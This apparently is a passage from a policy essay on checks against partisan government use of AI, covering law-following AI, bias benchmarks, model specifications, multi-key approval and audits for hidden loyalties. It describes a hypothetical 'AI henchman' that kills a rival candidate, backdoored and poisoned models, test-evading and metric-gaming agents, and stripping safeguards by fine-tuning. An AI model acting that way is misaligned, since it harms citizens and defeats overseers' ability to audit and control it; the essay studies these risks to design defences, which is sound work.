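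### Who holds the experts to account?

The main objection to independent bodies is that nobody elected their members. Roberts argues in *Slaughter* that when one president is responsible for the executive branch, voters know whom to thank for good decisions and remove for bad ones. He adds that insulating an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it, rather than taking it out of politics. He supports this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices.

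Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that boards with some protection can deal with complex problems free of "absolute partisan control", according to Mountain Media News' *High court issues split decisions on Trump’s control of executive board members*. She also pointed out that elected legislators chose to create these agencies and had done so for well over a century.

Roberts's argument is strongest for ordinary policy. If an agency sets a bad safety standard for cars, voters can blame the president and choose another. The argument is much weaker when a president might be using AI to decide what voters hear or whom the tax agency investigates, because voters can't punish an abuse they never learn about. This justifies protecting the people who look for such abuse and tell the public, but not letting unelected experts run AI policy as a whole. The Oppenheimer case shows that such experts can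 have enemies of their own.

The GAO shows how a watchdog can be protected without being beyond control. Its head serves a single 15-year term and so doesn't need to seek reappointment. Congress can remove the head only for reasons set out in law, and removal without impeachment requires either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The office publishes most of its reports, so others can challenge its evidence. However, the president nominates its head, and a Senate controlled by the president's party could confirm someone with little interest in looking for partisan use of AI.

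## Can limits on partisan use be built into the AI systems themselves?

Some limits can be built in. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal orders and to treat political parties alike, and an agency can set up a system so that no official can use its most sensitive functions alone. These limits would help most against an official who wants something clearly illegal and cannot alter the system. They would help much less against partisan acts that the law allows, or against a government that can retrain the model.

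### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, should serve their users loyally but only within the law. An agent would refuse an illegal order and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one.

They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing a re-election race orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers. A soldier would have a duty to disobey the order and might fear prison for following it, but an AI henchman would consider the law only if breaking it might get the president into trouble.

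Lawsuits are a weak deterrent here, because officials often have immunity and an AI agent is not a "person" whom a victim can sue under civil rights law. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose testing AI agents before agencies use them in sensitive roles, and rejecting any that score below a minimum. They compare this with the rules that keep most convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces.

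The idea depends on models that understand the law. GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time on one benchmark, but models recalled the rules only 59% of the time. Models have improved quickly since then. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022.

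A model that can do legal work may still break the law, so *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that tests should also measure whether AI systems follow legal rules. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and Ibrahim, 2025) is a test of this kind. It gives an agent an innocent request that could be fulfilled legally or illegally under EU law, then compares the agent's actions with the relevant statutes. A good score might still mislead, because *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement but miss its purpose. An agent told to help the governing party as much as the law allows might become very good at finding loopholes.

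### Which laws, and who decides what they mean?

O'Keefe and colleagues would start by requiring AI agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They think requiring agents to obey every law, even jaywalking rules, could be too burdensome. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and it is unclear how to apply that requirement to software. One option is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would probably have broken the law.

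Under the 1998 law against White House requests for tax audits, it is fairly clear that an AI agent at the tax agency should refuse an aide's request to audit a list of opposition donors. The agent should also report the request, because otherwise the aide could ask somebody else. But the agent might find nothing illegal in an audit selection rule that selected the same donors. Law-following AI can only be as strict as the law, and a party with a large enough majority can change the law.

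When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in every office at once. Some civil servants read statutes narrowly and others look to their purpose, whereas thousands of copies of one model would probably all read them the same way.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, since that keeps the final say with human judges. In making its prediction, the agent would have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as hiding evidence, bribing a judge or getting a pardon. The main weakness is that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

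Judges would also gain power. If one district judge could change how every government AI agent read a law, that judge would face great pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

### An order that government lawyers call lawful

An AI agent's actions can depend heavily on whose reading of the law it follows, as a dispute over White House records shows. The Presidential Records Act requires presidents to preserve their official records, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, declared the Act unconstitutional. Historians and press freedom groups sued. On 20 May 2026 Judge John Bates ordered most White House staff to comply, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). He found that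 the Act was probably constitutional and that there was a substantial risk staff were not keeping records.

Before the ruling, an AI agent that deferred to government lawyers would have deleted White House messages about investigating the opposition if an official had told it to. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, a February 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees". An agency could easily give an AI agent the same instruction, even though software is not an employee.

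An agent that predicted court rulings would probably have refused, because the Supreme Court upheld a similar law about President Nixon's records in 1977. Bates's decision suggests that the prediction would have been right, at least in the first court to hear the case. An agent designed to comply with court orders automatically could have started preserving the records as soon as he issued his order. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) raises automatic compliance as a topic for further research.

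This was an easier case than most, since there was a close precedent and somebody was able to sue. Most executive action never faces judicial review, as Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* notes. For doubtful orders, it may be better to ask how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the order is illegal, H the harm from obeying an illegal order and D the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when

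p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H).

Keeping some messages for a month does little harm, while deleting them is permanent. If the harm from refusing a legal order (D) is 1 and the harm from obeying an illegal one (H) is 20, the agent should refuse whenever the chance of illegality is above 1/21, or about 5%. For an order to shoot down an incoming missile, the values might be reversed, and the agent should refuse only above about 95%. These numbers are invented, and whoever sets them for a real system would have a lot of power over it. When the order concerns records, the agent could seal the files until a judge decides, instead of refusing permanently.

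A president might argue that Congress cannot impose any of this, because the president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably strengthens that argument. Congress might do better to attach conditions to the money that agencies spend on AI, though the limits of that power are also unsettled.

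### The "woke AI" order

The United States already requires the language models its federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, under Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office turned this into instructions for agencies in December 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models. They must also supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad answers. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that agencies had until 11 March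 2026 to change their purchasing rules. If a model breaks the rules and the company doesn't fix it in time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system.

Requiring disclosure seems sensible, and a company can satisfy the order by revealing its system prompt or test results without handing over the model. But Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak review of existing contracts. The guidance is also due to lapse on 11 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

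A more serious gap is that the order restricts what developers put into a model but not what officials do with it. It would not stop a ministry from buying a neutral model and instructing it to run fake accounts praising the governing party, because the slant would come from the user. The order also calls for exceptions for national security systems, where misuse would be hardest for outsiders to notice. It gives nobody a right to sue, so an opposition party could not use it to challenge the purchase of a chatbot that favoured the government.

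### How do researchers measure even-handedness?

Testers usually measure a model's even-handedness by giving it two requests that differ only in their politics. They might ask it to argue for the Republican approach to healthcare, then for the Democratic one, and compare the quality of the two essays. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with one of its own models as the judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

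A month earlier, OpenAI had tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, looking for signs of bias such as a model stating its own political opinion or covering only one side. It reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any bias. Both companies were evaluating their own models, although Anthropic released its test so that others could repeat it.

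People outside the companies see more bias. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly every model leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

The results also depend on the task used in the test. Grok 4 came close to the top of Anthropic's ranking, but a later version overwhelmingly chose Republicans when Convovo asked it to pick candidates. The model may have changed between the tests, but a model could also write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when it has to choose.

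Researchers could use the same method to test law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that an agent might learn a false pattern in training and refuse men's requests more often than women's. An agent could also learn to refuse one party's requests more often than another's. To check for this, a tester could give the agent identical orders of doubtful legality, some from a Republican president and some from a Democratic one, and compare how often it refuses each.

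### Who defines neutrality?

Whoever sets the test can partly choose which models pass. Suppose that model A is even-handed on 90% of economic topics and 60% of cultural ones, and model B on 60% of economic topics and 90% of cultural ones. If the test has equal numbers of economic and cultural topics, each model scores 75%. If four-fifths of the topics are cultural, A scores 66% and B scores 84%. An office that set a pass mark of 70% could exclude A by choosing the topics after seeing how each model had done.

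Trump's order also builds one side's concerns into the definition. It requires "nonpartisan" tools, but the only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order cites some real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. But a model asked whether unconscious bias affects hiring should describe the research, and its developer cannot be sure whether an agency would call that answer truthful or dogmatic. Since the developer may have to pay if the agency objects, it has a reason to make the model avoid the subject. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

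A future Democratic president could keep the wording but replace DEI with "climate denial". Republicans would probably see at once that the rule was not neutral. A better version would name no ideology and have a bipartisan body choose the questions before any company submitted a model.

### What developers' published rules say

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. The January 2026 edition absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude should also refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic requests it, which the document compares to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process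 is fair, whether courts and elections can still check the people involved, and whether they are acting openly.

The absolute ban would probably not cover an audit of 300 donors, so Claude would have to use its judgment. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An agency could therefore be using a model whose rules the public has never seen.

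The late 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rule out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. They give less detail than Anthropic's document on how to recognise an illegitimate attempt to hold on to power, but they are more specific about persuasion and prohibit the model from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. That rule would cover fake accounts aimed at voters in close districts, if the model could recognise the purpose of the messages.

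Davidson and colleagues want specifications and government contracts to go further. They propose that governments adopt a rule that state AI must not serve partisan interests, and that AI systems doing research refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. Forethought warns that these lines are hard to draw, because a model that refuses too much is useless. For instance, a health department may want a map of districts with low vaccination rates, and the same map might show the governing party where it needs votes.

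### Dividing control over a system

One way to protect such rules is to stop any one person from controlling the whole system. Congress could set the minimum content of the specification, and the developer would write the rest and train the model. A separate body would test it, and people outside the agency would approve sensitive uses and keep the records. The most important division is probably between training and testing, since a trainer who also wrote the test could hide almost anything.

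Requiring several parties to approve a use of AI works like a safe with several keys. Suppose an official wants the tax agency's AI to search the returns of people on a list. The system runs the search only if enough keyholders approve. Assume each keyholder has a 30% chance of approving an improper search and a 95% chance of approving a proper one, independently of the others.

| Rule | Improper search goes ahead | Proper search goes ahead | Improper search goes ahead if two keyholders always say yes |
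|---|---|---|---|
| All three keyholders must agree | 2.7% | 86% | 30% |
| Any three of five must agree | 16% | 99.9% | 66% |

Requiring all five keyholders to agree blocks far more abuse but also stops about one proper search in seven. The last column, which matters most for partisan use, shows that an improper search is about four times as likely to go ahead if the president can choose two of the five keyholders.

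Software alone might not be enough to enforce the rule, because an administrator could switch it off. A stronger method is to encrypt the tax returns and split the decryption key into five pieces, so that any three can rebuild the key but two reveal nothing about it. The system should also unlock the returns for only one search at a time. Otherwise, an official could get approval for a legitimate search and keep a copy of all the returns.

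It is hard to find keyholders whom the president does not control. The head of the Government Accountability Office is one candidate, but Congress can remove that officer, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Giving one of the keys to a court would probably be safer legally, since judges already approve search warrants.

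The same approach could work for the use of force. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and restricting where autonomous weapons can operate so that a government cannot easily turn them on its domestic opponents. Davidson and colleagues also suggest buying military AI from several suppliers so that one compromised model could not control everything.

### Auditing for secret loyalties

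An auditor can question a model to look for a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, but may still miss it. If the loyalty appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 random conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. The auditor would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model that could detect tests might never show the loyalty during one.

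Researchers have already built models with hidden triggers. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This was a simple backdoor rather than a full loyalty, but a trigger tied to an election date might work similarly.

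Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the training data and training code as well. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish on cue, and those documents were a tiny fraction of the largest model's training data. A loyalty would be more complicated to plant than gibberish, but auditors may still be looking for very few documents among millions.

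Preventing secret changes may be easier than finding them afterwards. Davidson and colleagues want security strong enough to stop even senior executives from altering a model unnoticed. A company could require two people from different teams to approve every change to the training code, and keep a record that neither can edit. The rule would also protect engineers, who could cite it to refuse an improper request from the chief executive.

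### Can whoever controls training change the rules?

The main objection to all of these limits is that whoever trains a model can remove them. Qi and colleagues (2023) stripped most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by training it further on ten harmful examples. A government with its own copy of a law-following model could presumably do something similar, and a new president could order a new specification on the first day in office.

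Supporters reply that published specifications and outside audits would at least make the change visible. If a ban on partisan use disappeared from the specification, journalists and the opposition could ask why. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect some to survive because no one person can remove them. They also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw an easy opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards might prevent an attempt.

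This reply is convincing for a public chatbot but weaker for a classified system, because an auditor might approve one model while the agency quietly ran another. To help detect this, the auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the approved model, which changes if anyone alters any part of it. Secure hardware in the agency's data centre would then report the fingerprint of the model actually running. The check would also need to cover the system prompt, because officials could use it to slant the answers without altering the model.

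Someone outside the executive branch would have to receive the results. Congress could require agencies to notify the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees before changing a specification and, except in an emergency, to wait a short time between the notice and the change. Congress would also need to put the limits into law, because after the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a developer that adds them voluntarily may lose the contract to one that doesn't.
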